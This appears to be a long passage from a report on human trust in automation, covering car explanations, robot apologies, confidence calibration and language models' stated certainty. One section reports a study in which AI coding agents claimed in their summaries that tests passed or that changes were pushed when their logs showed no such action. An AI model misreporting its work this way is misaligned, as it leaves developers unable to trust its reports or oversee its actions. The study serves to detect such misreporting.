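Explanations come closer than gauges and graded alarms to the contextual message described earlier, because they can cover both what is happening and why. *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo et al., 2015) tested these two parts in a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Some drivers heard what the car was doing, such as braking, some heard why, such as an obstacle ahead, and some heard both.

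Drivers who heard only how the car was acting drove worst. Those who heard both how it was acting and why drove most safely, but they also had more negative feelings about the experience. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, so a designer who relied on ratings alone would have chosen a message that led to less safe driving than the combined one.

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, varied when drivers heard an explanation and whether it was accurate. The simulated car prompted 30 drivers to take over in situations such as fog and roadworks. On the first drive, a small humanoid robot told them what was happening and why without being asked. On the second, it told them only what was happening, and they could ask for more. For 15 drivers, all the information was accurate. For the other 15, one of the three pieces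 of information about an event was wrong.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly with the accuracy of the information or with how the robot gave it. Drivers did notice the errors, since perceived reliability was lower with the inaccurate robot (an average accuracy rating of 4.9 out of 7) than with the accurate one (5.7).

Drivers took longer to take control with the inaccurate robot (2.45 seconds) than with the accurate one (1.54 seconds). The researchers suggest that drivers needed time to check the inaccurate robot's statements against the road. Giving the reason unprompted made no difference to take-over time, but with the inaccurate robot it led to a higher top speed after the take-over, about 90 kilometres an hour instead of 85.

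The drivers reported that the on-demand robot required more effort, but no other measure of workload differed. Nine of the 30 never asked it for more information. Some pointed out that asking questions during a take-over could be dangerous. Eighteen drivers preferred to hear everything at once, and 12 preferred the shorter message.

Taylor and colleagues also counted how often drivers obeyed a take-over request, which they treat as a sign of trust. Drivers with the on-demand robot obeyed less often when its information was inaccurate. Accuracy made no significant difference when the robot gave explanations unprompted, and the researchers infer that these explanations led drivers to trust the inaccurate robot too much.

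The evidence for that inference is weak. Drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests in the experiment. The test result for the on-demand robot is consistent with four drivers with the inaccurate version each refusing a request and everyone with the accurate version obeying. The requests also marked real limits of the automation even when some details were wrong, so refusing one was not necessarily good judgement. Every driver also encountered the on-demand robot second, so practice and earlier experience of its errors could have contributed to the difference.

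The drawback of long explanations is more obvious when time is short. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment by Mourant and colleagues (2015) in which longer spoken messages cancelled the benefit of a highly reliable collision-avoidance system. They also cite reviews of time-critical tasks in which adding the system's reasoning to its plan and predictions raised trust but lowered performance. The drivers in Hopkins's experiment had only six seconds between the beep and the failure. Driving experiments may therefore underestimate the value of explanations in a control room, where operators often have more time.

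### Explanations that are wrong

A faulty system may also give a faulty explanation. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) studied errors in the explanation without errors in the driving. Online, 232 people watched short videos of a simulated automated car, such as one braking for a pedestrian. Each person saw nine situations three times, with the same correct driving but a different explanation each time. One explanation was accurate, one gave the wrong reason (a cyclist instead of a pedestrian), and one got both the action and the reason wrong (merging to avoid a cyclist).

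| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car, 0–10 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving ability, 0–10 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, 0–10 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The explanation errors lowered people's ratings of the driving, although the driving never changed. This may be a sensible response, though Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may have a perception problem that will affect its driving next time. Participants were using information about the car's process to judge its future performance. Their inference would have been wrong if the car had recognised the pedestrian and only the program that wrote the explanation had failed, but they had no way to tell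 which part had failed.

When the car misdescribed its action, people lost about half a point more confidence in its driving if the described action would have caused an accident. This suggests that people consider an error's potential consequences and do not simply count errors, which is consistent with the different reactions to false and unnecessary alarms described earlier.

Every condition in the experiment included explanations, so it cannot show whether an explanation that is sometimes wrong is better or worse than none. The errors were also easy to spot because people saw the same situation three times, could see the road for themselves, and did not have to drive. They may miss such errors in less familiar tasks. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and colleagues in which people without specialist knowledge tended to accept a system's wrong explanations.

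Wright and colleagues (2020) studied a simulated robot that showed the reasoning behind its decisions while it worked with a squad of soldiers. People trusted it more when it made no errors. Taylor and colleagues conclude from this experiment and the one by Kraus and colleagues described earlier that explanations can reduce the damage that errors do to trust, but that a small amount of information about an unreliable system seems to have no effect. Protecting trust in this way is desirable only if the system still deserves it.

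Findings conflict on how detailed information about an automated aid's workings affects performance. In a target-recognition experiment by Entin and Entin (1996), such information led to the best performance when the aid was reliable and the worst when it was not. Seong and Bisantz (2008) found instead that it reduced the harm done by an unreliable aid. The results could differ because of whether the information lets people identify individual errors. An explanation that sounds equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong does not help people identify errors, so it encourages them to follow wrong advice.

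### Separating context from attention and time

Few of these experiments can show that context itself made the difference, because a richer display usually changes other things too. It may be easier to notice, appear earlier or give people more to do.

| Experiment | What people received | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | A warning or nothing | The warning attracted attention and told drivers to brake |
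| McGuirl and Sarter | Overall reliability or changing confidence | Changes on the display may have prompted pilots to check the aircraft |
| Seppelt and Lee (2007) | A continuous display or none | Movement may have drawn attention to the car ahead |
| Hopkins | A request or a gauge | The gauge gave 26 seconds' notice instead of 6 |
| Koo and colleagues | How, why or both | The combined message was longer |
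| Taylor and colleagues | Reasons unprompted or on request | The order of the drives was fixed |

Du, Huang and Yang avoid much of this problem because they gave all participants numbers about the same detector. Their result depends on which numbers people saw, so it is good evidence that content matters. Koo and colleagues also varied the content of a spoken message. Participants who heard only how the car was acting drove poorly, which suggests that extra sound alone does not help. Neither experiment tested a message that identified a failed component and explained what still worked.

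A more direct test would give every driver the same beep at the same moment. One group would then hear "Take over now", and the other would hear "Steering is failing, brakes work". The messages are similarly short, but only the second describes the failure. The researchers could give half of each group 6 seconds' notice and the other half 26 seconds, to see whether the description helps only when drivers have time to use it. They would also need to test several kinds of failure, including some in which the obvious response is wrong, because drivers don't need a diagnosis if braking is always the right response.

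Such an experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. With 15 people in each group, as in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, comparing two groups will detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 25% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 64 people in each group. The null results for trust and workload in the smaller experiments are therefore compatible with moderate effects in either direction.

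## Telling people about failure modes before and after they occur

A driver with six seconds to take over has little time for an explanation, but designers and trainers can also describe a system's weaknesses before anyone uses it, or explain a failure once the danger has passed. In both cases, knowing the conditions under which a system fails often helps users more than knowing its failure rate.

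### When a system fails

Suppose an aid is right 98 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 58 per cent of the time in poor ones. Clear conditions make up 80 per cent of cases, so its overall reliability is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90 per cent. In 1,000 cases, it makes 16 errors in the 800 clear cases and 84 in the 200 poor ones.

An operator who knows only the average has no basis for choosing which cases to check. If a check takes one minute and always reveals an error, and an undetected error wastes 20 minutes, the costs per 1,000 cases are:

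| What the operator checks | Minutes spent checking | Errors missed | Total minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 200 cases at random | 200 | 80 | 1,800 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The 200 cases in poor conditions | 200 | 16 | 520 |

Someone who knows only the 90 per cent figure does best to check everything. Knowing the two separate figures roughly halves the time lost.

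Some operators cannot check a result and have to choose between the aid's answer and their own. Always following the aid gives 90 per cent accuracy. Operators who are right 80 per cent of the time on their own, in all conditions, can reach 94.4 per cent by following the aid only in clear conditions and using their own answer otherwise. The manufacturer would have to remove 44 per cent of the aid's errors to give the same accuracy to an operator who always follows it. As with the confidence levels described earlier, the gain is smaller if poor conditions also make the task harder for the operator, and it disappears if the operator's accuracy in those conditions falls to 58 per cent.

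However, operators can use this knowledge only if they can recognise the conditions in time. An operator who identifies three-quarters of the poor cases and checks only those will catch about 63 of the 84 errors. If people can see no pattern in the aid's errors, a list of conditions will not help.

### Reasons that raise trust too far

Several experiments have found that faults need not lower trust when people know about them in advance, although manufacturers may worry that people will not use a system if they hear about its weaknesses. Knowing about a fault may help preserve trust by leaving less uncertainty about what the system will do. This fits Muir and Moray's finding that variable pump errors damaged trust more than larger constant ones, which operators could correct for.

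*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) found that explaining why an automated aid might err can increase people's trust in it and reliance on it, even when that trust is unwarranted. In three studies, Cameron University students looked for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid's help, much as in the 2001 experiments described earlier. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

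An explanation can therefore prevent disuse of a good aid but also encourage misuse of a bad one. Suppose an aid is wrong on 40 slides out of 100 because it mistakes tree stumps for soldiers. A true explanation may make each error seem understandable, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors. It can help people decide which answers to accept only if they know how often stumps cause errors or can spot a stump themselves.

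### Warning drivers about malfunctions

In the second of two simulator experiments at Ulm University in Germany, published in 2019, giving participants open information before an automated drive prevented a temporary drop in trust after a malfunction.

In the first experiment, 31 people supervised a car that drove itself along a motorway while they played a game on a tablet. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. Partway through, the car reached a planned limit and prompted them to take over. Average trust fell from 5.5 to 5.3, then returned to 5.5 after the next automated manoeuvre.

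The car later malfunctioned for 16 of the participants. It gave a visual and audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 but returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre. By the seventh manoeuvre, their trust did not differ significantly from that of the 15 people who had experienced no malfunction.

Trust did not recover in the same way after a second take-over request at the end of the drive, and was still falling at the last rating in both groups. Only one more automated stretch followed that request, so recovery may have needed more time. Participants may also have concluded that such requests would keep coming, in which case lower trust might have been more accurate.

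The second experiment had 47 participants in four groups and did not use take-over requests. The researchers told half of them that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. These participants also received detailed instructions about the stop and experienced one in practice. The others learned only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

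| | Before malfunction | Just after | After the next manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Reasons and practice | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Before the drive, trust averaged 5.2 among participants who had learned about the weakness and 5.3 among the rest, a difference that was not significant. Low initial expectations therefore probably don't explain the smaller drop in trust.

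The second experiment combined the information with the practice, so it cannot separate their effects. In the first experiment, everyone had experienced a malfunction during practice without learning the cause, yet trust still fell when another occurred. This suggests that practice alone was not enough to prevent the drop, although the comparison is between different groups in different experiments.

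The evidence for the benefit is also limited. The researchers found a significant dip in trust in the group given little information and none in the other group, but they did not test whether the two groups' dips differed from each other. The groups had only 11 and 12 people, and trust in the group given little information recovered after one manoeuvre. The researchers also did not test whether people who knew about reflections watched the road more closely near white trucks, which would matter more for safety than a steady trust rating.

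### Showing the public an AI model's limits

In the driving experiment, participants learned of a specific cause. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a broader warning with an explainable AI (XAI) system that assesses skin lesions. Each of 418 adults in the UK saw 15 cases. Each case came with the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the case resembled the training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

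Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, and three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal.

The demonstration did not reliably change general trust in the system. People who saw it did rate individual cases differently from people who saw no examples. How well those ratings matched the AI's performance also differed between the two groups on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. But people who saw the demonstration did not differ significantly from people who saw one confident and one unconfident prediction without it, so the effect may come from the examples and the demonstration together.

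Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising because participants did not learn which predictions were right.

The set of 15 cases that participants saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched performance, while the briefing explained about 3 per cent. The researchers infer that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But some of this effect may be arithmetic. If everyone gives a trust rating of 70, they will be about 3 points off when the AI is right in 10 of 15 cases, and about 17 points off when it is right in 13. The sets would then differ in calibration even if nobody had noticed anything. The set explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the raw trust ratings, which is better evidence of how much people noticed.

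The warning was also hard to apply because someone looking at a prediction could not tell whether a small change to the image would alter the result. An app could make the warning more useful by rotating and blurring each image itself, then showing how much the score changed.

### Manuals and training

Carmakers usually describe the weaknesses of their automated systems in the owner's manual, which drivers seldom read. Airlines also began by adding pages to their manuals. The operating manual for the Boeing 727-200 had 342 pages in 1970, a typical manual for the 757 had 1,500 in 1983, and the Airbus A320's had about 2,700 by 2019.

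In 2019, researchers at NASA and the University of California, San Diego, drew on this history to propose what drivers of partly automated cars should learn. Airlines had found that pilots also needed training in how the automation worked, how it affected their own attention and how it changed the job of flying. A 1988 crash shows why a technical description is not enough. The crew chatted before take-off and forgot to set the wing flaps. The warning system that should have alerted them was not working, and 14 people died. Pilots need to know that a warning can fail silently, and that they are likely to check less carefully when they have one.

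The proposal is to teach drivers mainly what they can act on. They should know that mud on the grille can disable the radar sensor that adaptive cruise control depends on, but they don't need to know how the sensor works in detail. A load on the roof can block a camera, and a bumper sticker can cover a rear sensor. Drivers can check for all of these before setting off. On the road, they can watch for the car ahead swerving around a stopped vehicle, which the cruise control may not have time to detect and respond to.

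These examples tell drivers how to recognise a condition and what to do about it. But a list of known weaknesses can give drivers false confidence in situations it doesn't cover, so the proposal includes a warning that even the system's engineers don't know every way it can fail, and that a software update can change how the car behaves.

Part of the evidence for the new training is that US airline crashes became much rarer in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as airlines were adopting it. The researchers argue that little else changed at the time. The timing is suggestive, but better ground-proximity warning systems also entered service in that period, so training may not explain the whole decline.

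Drivers are also harder to train than pilots. They borrow and rent unfamiliar cars, and 20 per cent of respondents in a survey the researchers cite did not know whether their own car had certain automated functions. The researchers concede that reminding drivers of the limits of their attention has had little success. Even drivers who know about a weakness may not act on it in time, as happened at the junction in Hopkins's experiment.

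Training does not fully protect people from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that interfaces contribute to this bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends consistent designs and clear explanations when a new version departs from what existing users know. Training before the first drive cannot help much if the display later makes a failed sensor look like a working one.

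### Explanation, apology, denial and promise

After a failure, designers can try to restore trust through what the system tells its users. Researchers call this trust repair. Most of the recent work concerns robots, which often use explanations, apologies, denials or promises. The harbour aid could use any of these after labelling a boat as clutter in heavy rain:

| Strategy | Possible message | What the operator can do differently |
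|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "Rain disturbed the comparison between sweeps." | Check echoes in rain |
| Apology | "Sorry, that label was wrong." | Correct this label |
| Denial | "The label was correct." | Nothing useful, because the claim is false |
| Promise | "This will not happen again." | Nothing, unless someone has fixed the cause |

In practice, messages often combine strategies. The delivery robots in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) could give a short explanation, such as that they had mixed up the room numbers. A longer explanation included a cause (a smudge on the cameras), a repair (a member of staff had cleaned the lens) and a promise that the mistake would not recur. If the longer explanation restored more trust than the short one, any of these could be the reason.

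*When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for all four trust-repair strategies. One reason may be that their effects depend on what people think caused the failure. For example, apologies can help when people put the error down to a lack of competence. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which summarises experiments on human–robot interaction (HRI), reports that apologies in which the robot accepted responsibility restored trust better than denials. In some conditions, denying the error was worse than making no attempt to repair trust.

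In Bai and Chen's experiment with a navigation robot, explanations that blamed external factors restored trust best, and those that blamed a lack of integrity restored it least. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two may be compatible because a robot can admit an error and still give an external cause, as in "Rain disturbed the signal, so the label was wrong."

Whether the stated cause is true matters more to operators. A manufacturer that chooses messages only for their effect on trust has a reason to blame rain for a software fault. Operators would then check echoes in rain and overlook errors the same fault causes in calm weather.

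Apologies also have a limited effect on beliefs about ability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated a robot before and after a success, a scripted failure and an apology. After the apology, ratings of the robot's communication recovered strongly, but ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This seems reasonable, since an apology is direct evidence of how the robot communicates but little evidence of how well it will do the next task.

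Because the participants rated the robot before and after the same apology, some of the recovery may have come from time or reflection. Trust in the Ulm car recovered without any apology. Comparison with a group that saw the failure but heard no apology would show how much the apology added.

*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts to repair trust. If an aid still fails in 10 per cent of uses, a promise that it will make no more errors has only a 12 per cent chance of holding for the next 20 uses. Apologies, explanations and promises also become less effective as failures accumulate. This can protect people, because a machine that keeps failing should not regain their trust each time it apologises.

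The timing of a message about a failure may change how people act on it. *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated evacuation in which more people followed a robot that tried to repair trust during the emergency than one that tried after its mistake. A message may influence people more when they are about to decide. Designers should be especially careful then, because people who follow a faulty robot have little chance to find out that its reassurance was wrong.

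### Restoring trust or correcting it

Whether higher trust is better depends on how reliable the system is and how people use it, but most studies of trust repair treat a return to higher trust as success.

The operator described earlier is right 80 per cent of the time alone and uses an aid only if he thinks it is more accurate than he is. If an apology raises his estimate of an aid's accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent, he starts using it again. The same apology and rise in trust make him ten percentage points more accurate if the aid is really right 90 per cent of the time, but ten points less accurate if it is right 70 per cent of the time.

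People's ratings of a system can also be poor predictors of their behaviour. In an experiment in a campus building, a robot led people to a room by a roundabout route and then guided them during a simulated fire emergency. Even those who had rated it a bad guide followed it. Changing their ratings might not have changed what they did. However, the participants had little time to think and may have felt pressure to follow the experimenters' procedure.

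A corrective message should depend on why trust and reliability differ. If an operator has overreacted to a single error, it helps to show the aid's longer record. An operator whose estimate of the aid's reliability drops from 95 to 76 per cent after one failure, as in the delta-rule example, can correct it after learning that the aid has made 50 errors in its last 1,000 uses. But if the aid has become less reliable, the lower trust may be right, and the message should not try to reverse it.

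If failures occur mainly in certain conditions, the message should name those conditions. Accuracy could then improve even if the operator's overall trust stayed the same.

Designers can also change what the system does after it fails. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* found that people became less willing to give a robot more work after as few as two errors. It recommends that robots combine apologies with corrective action and, after repeated errors, switch to a verification mode, ask a person to confirm the result, or use a safer alternative. These measures can keep the next error from causing harm even if they don't restore trust.

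After engineers repair a fault, operators who remember the earlier failures may trust the system too little. These operators need to know what the engineers changed and how they tested the repair. If the harbour aid failed in heavy rain, for example, the engineers would have to test the repaired aid in heavy rain.

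## AI systems that fail without detecting it

A fault message can appear only if something detects the fault. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* gave a poor warning of its failure, but it did detect that it had lost the satellite signal. A learned system, which gets its behaviour from training examples instead of rules that engineers wrote, can produce a wrong answer while every component works, so there may be no event to trigger a message.

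Suppose the harbour aid is a neural network, and it labels a small fibreglass boat as clutter. A self-test would find nothing wrong. To be sure of the error, a monitor would have to work out that the echo came from a boat, and a monitor that could always do that would make the aid unnecessary. Practical detectors look for indirect signs of trouble, such as low confidence or an unusual input, but some errors produce no such signs.

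*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes an Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its driving system had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations, but these did not include the conditions of the crash. The system coped poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by crossing away from a junction or walking beside a bicycle. US investigators found that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

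### What a confidence score can detect

Many learned systems calculate a probability for each possible answer. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also state, when asked, the percentage chance that an answer is correct. Designers can use either figure to flag answers that need checking.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and states one of two levels of confidence each time:

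| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |

The usual measure of calibration for such figures is the expected calibration error (ECE). It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and weights it by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = 0.60 × |0.95 − 0.90| + 0.40 × |0.80 − 0.60| = 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11

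The system's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. If it flags every answer given with 80 per cent confidence, it flags 40 answers, of which 16 are wrong and 24 are correct. The other 6 of the 22 errors have 95 per cent confidence and are not flagged, so an operator who checks only flagged answers will miss them.

An engineer could remove the calibration error by changing the two labels to 90 and 60 per cent, but the system would still flag the same 40 answers and miss the same 6 errors. The system would also be perfectly calibrated if it assigned 78 per cent to every answer, but that score would not help anyone decide which answers to check. A useful score for that decision needs discrimination, meaning that it separates right answers from wrong ones.

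Researchers often measure discrimination with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The score in the example has an AUC of 0.71 both before and after the relabelling.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that language models can estimate their average error rate well without being able to tell which answers are wrong. It cites an average AUC of 0.79, across 30 combinations of models and tasks, for semantic entropy, which puts the same question to a model several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. This method works when a model's wrong answers vary, but not when the model repeats the same wrong answer every time.

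*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks, where users most need accurate confidence, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who relied on the models' stated confidence to decide which answers to check would check too many easy answers and too few hard ones.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task in its title. For five of them, stated confidence either carried no information about whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence also differed widely and consistently between models, so a user who asked two models and believed the more confident one would mostly be choosing the model that always sounds surer. Guessing a writer's age is an unusual task,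 and the AUC of 0.79 suggests that other tasks allow better signals, at least from methods that don't rely on what the model states. But a designer cannot assume that a stated percentage will be informative on a new task without testing it there.

### Unfamiliar inputs, abstention and second opinions

A detector can compare each input with the data the system learned from instead of looking at the system's output. The skin-lesion AI described earlier had a reliability score of this kind. The approach suits conditions such as fog that change a whole image, but an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output. If the harbour office buys a sharper radar, every echo may look unfamiliar even though the aid still labels it correctly. A familiar-looking input can also lead to a wrong output, as with the fibreglass boat, whose weak echo closely resembles the clutter in the training data.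 Konaev and colleagues also mention an algorithm that mistook an image of a turtle for a gun after pixel changes invisible to the human eye.

When a detector finds a sign of trouble, the system can decline to answer. If the system in the example withholds its 40 less confident answers, its error rate falls from 22 to 10 per cent, but the user loses 24 of the 78 right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* describes a model with a well-calibrated score that has to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent, leaving it answering fewer than 40 questions in every 100. According to the paper, most leading models seldom decline to answer and have high error rates as a result.

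Abstention also requires someone to handle the cases the system declines. A harbour officer can look at an unlabelled echo, but a driver on a motorway may have only a few seconds to take over.

Another remedy is to compare the system's output with that of a separate source. As with an operator's own second opinion, this helps less when the same conditions cause errors in both. Suppose the harbour aid and a camera each mislabel 10 objects in 100, and an operator looks at every object on which they disagree. The operator will catch 9 of the aid's 10 errors if the errors are unrelated, but only 4 if fog causes both to mislabel the same 6 objects.

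Asking a language model to check its own answer provides even less independence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that every model tested assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as the model's own than when it appeared to come from the user, which made calibration worse. The paper recommends presenting the answer as if the user had written it. This removes one bias but leaves the gaps in the model's training that may have caused the error.

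### What users believe about a model's answers

Chatbots seldom show a confidence score, so users have to judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used experiments with 301 people in the United States to test how well users can do this. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025.

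In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with the explanations it gave by default, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores based on the models' internal probabilities. The participants could not see those scores.

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's score | AUC of people's estimates |
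|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal scores contained useful information.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers, to get a roughly even spread of model confidence, included more questions that were difficult for the models than an ordinary set would contain. GPT-3.5 answered only 55 per cent correctly, so someone with a fair idea of its usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on this set. The finding about discrimination does not depend on the choice of questions in the same way, because it concerns how people rank the answers.

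In the second experiment, 179 other people read answers that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Their estimates of how likely each answer was to be correct followed these phrases closely. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with a long explanation and 0.57 with none).

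The researchers then selected the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This is a simulation, because no participant used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. Over a longer period, people might learn to rely on the phrases more, or stop noticing them.

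Better estimates did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled a model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have another way to find the right one, as in the income-prediction experiment described earlier.

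The models in these experiments are now old, and newer studies have examined related questions rather than repeating the comparison. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern about overreliance beyond English. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested different styles of explanation and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Confidence matched accuracy better on census data than on data about students, so the task seemed to matter more than the style.

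People can also misjudge how well they perform with a model. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* summarises a study led by Aalto University in Finland, in which people who used AI for reasoning tasks overestimated how well they had done. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that the AI scored higher alone than those people did with its help, because they sometimes accepted its wrong advice or overrode its right advice. An operator who overrates their results with an aid has less reason to look for errors.

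### What agents report about their own work

AI agents carry out a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs, and usually finish with a written summary. A developer who delegated the task may read little besides this summary. The model that did the work also writes it, so a mistake in the work can carry over into the summary.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' summaries of real coding sessions with automatic logs of their actions. In the 5,115 of 5,851 sessions they could score, the summary mentioned 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions on average.

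That figure sounds worse than it is. The median session had 59 actions, the median summary made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Even if all four claims matched, they would cover only about 7 per cent of the actions. Developers also don't need to hear about every file an agent opened.

It is more worrying when an agent makes a claim that none of its actions support. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching test files without running a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log showed no push. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and judged 63 unsupported. They sampled these from claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so the result does not measure how common unsupported claims are overall.

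A language model had judged the same 99 claims and accepted 37 of the 63 that the human check rejected, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A developer using such a model as a second opinion would have received false reassurance about more than half of the unsupported claims.

Developers would not have spotted the problem from the summary's length or detail either. In sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, summaries omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. When agents departed from their stated plans, their summaries tended to resemble the plan more than the work. This comparison is coarse because it uses only the order of six broad types of action. The typical session also showed no drift in either direction.

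Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could flag any result an agent claims without a matching check in the log. The message might read, "The summary reports that all tests passed, but the log shows no test run." Software could produce this fault message in context because the log does not depend on what the agent writes. It would not catch a passing test that tested the wrong thing. People may also overestimate how much such messages help them. The paper cites earlier user studies in which an interface for finding agents' errors improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

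### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Before delegating a task, a user needs to know how often the agent completes tasks of that kind. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length it completes in four out of five.

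METR originally estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50 per cent success and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Extending METR's fitted curve, in which success depends on the logarithm of task length, gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90 per cent and well under a minute at 99 per cent. The tests were too few and too noisy to support the 90 and 99 per cent figures, but these figures illustrate how much shorter the tasks become when a user needs near-certain success.

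The two horizons can also rank models differently. In METR's first estimates of two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80 per cent, Opus 4.5 had lost that lead, with a horizon of 27 minutes compared with 32, though a difference this small could easily be chance. These figures illustrate the difference between capability and dependability, but newer models have much longer horizons at both levels.

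A success rate also does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. An agent with a 60 per cent success rate might complete the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time and fail the other 40, so its user could learn which tasks to delegate. Another agent might have a 60 per cent chance of completing any task on each attempt. It would complete a given task eight times in a row only 1.7 per cent of the time, and the user could learn little from one success about the next attempt.

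Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures that separately assess consistency between attempts, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which includes how much harm failures do. They tested 14 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

### Tesla's cars in fog and glare

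Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The system relies on cameras, and its degradation detector is meant to recognise when something such as glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view and to alert the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of this detector in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The notice opening the analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation. It alleges a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". Detection and warning are separate problems, because a better warning cannot help if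 the car does not detect the fog.

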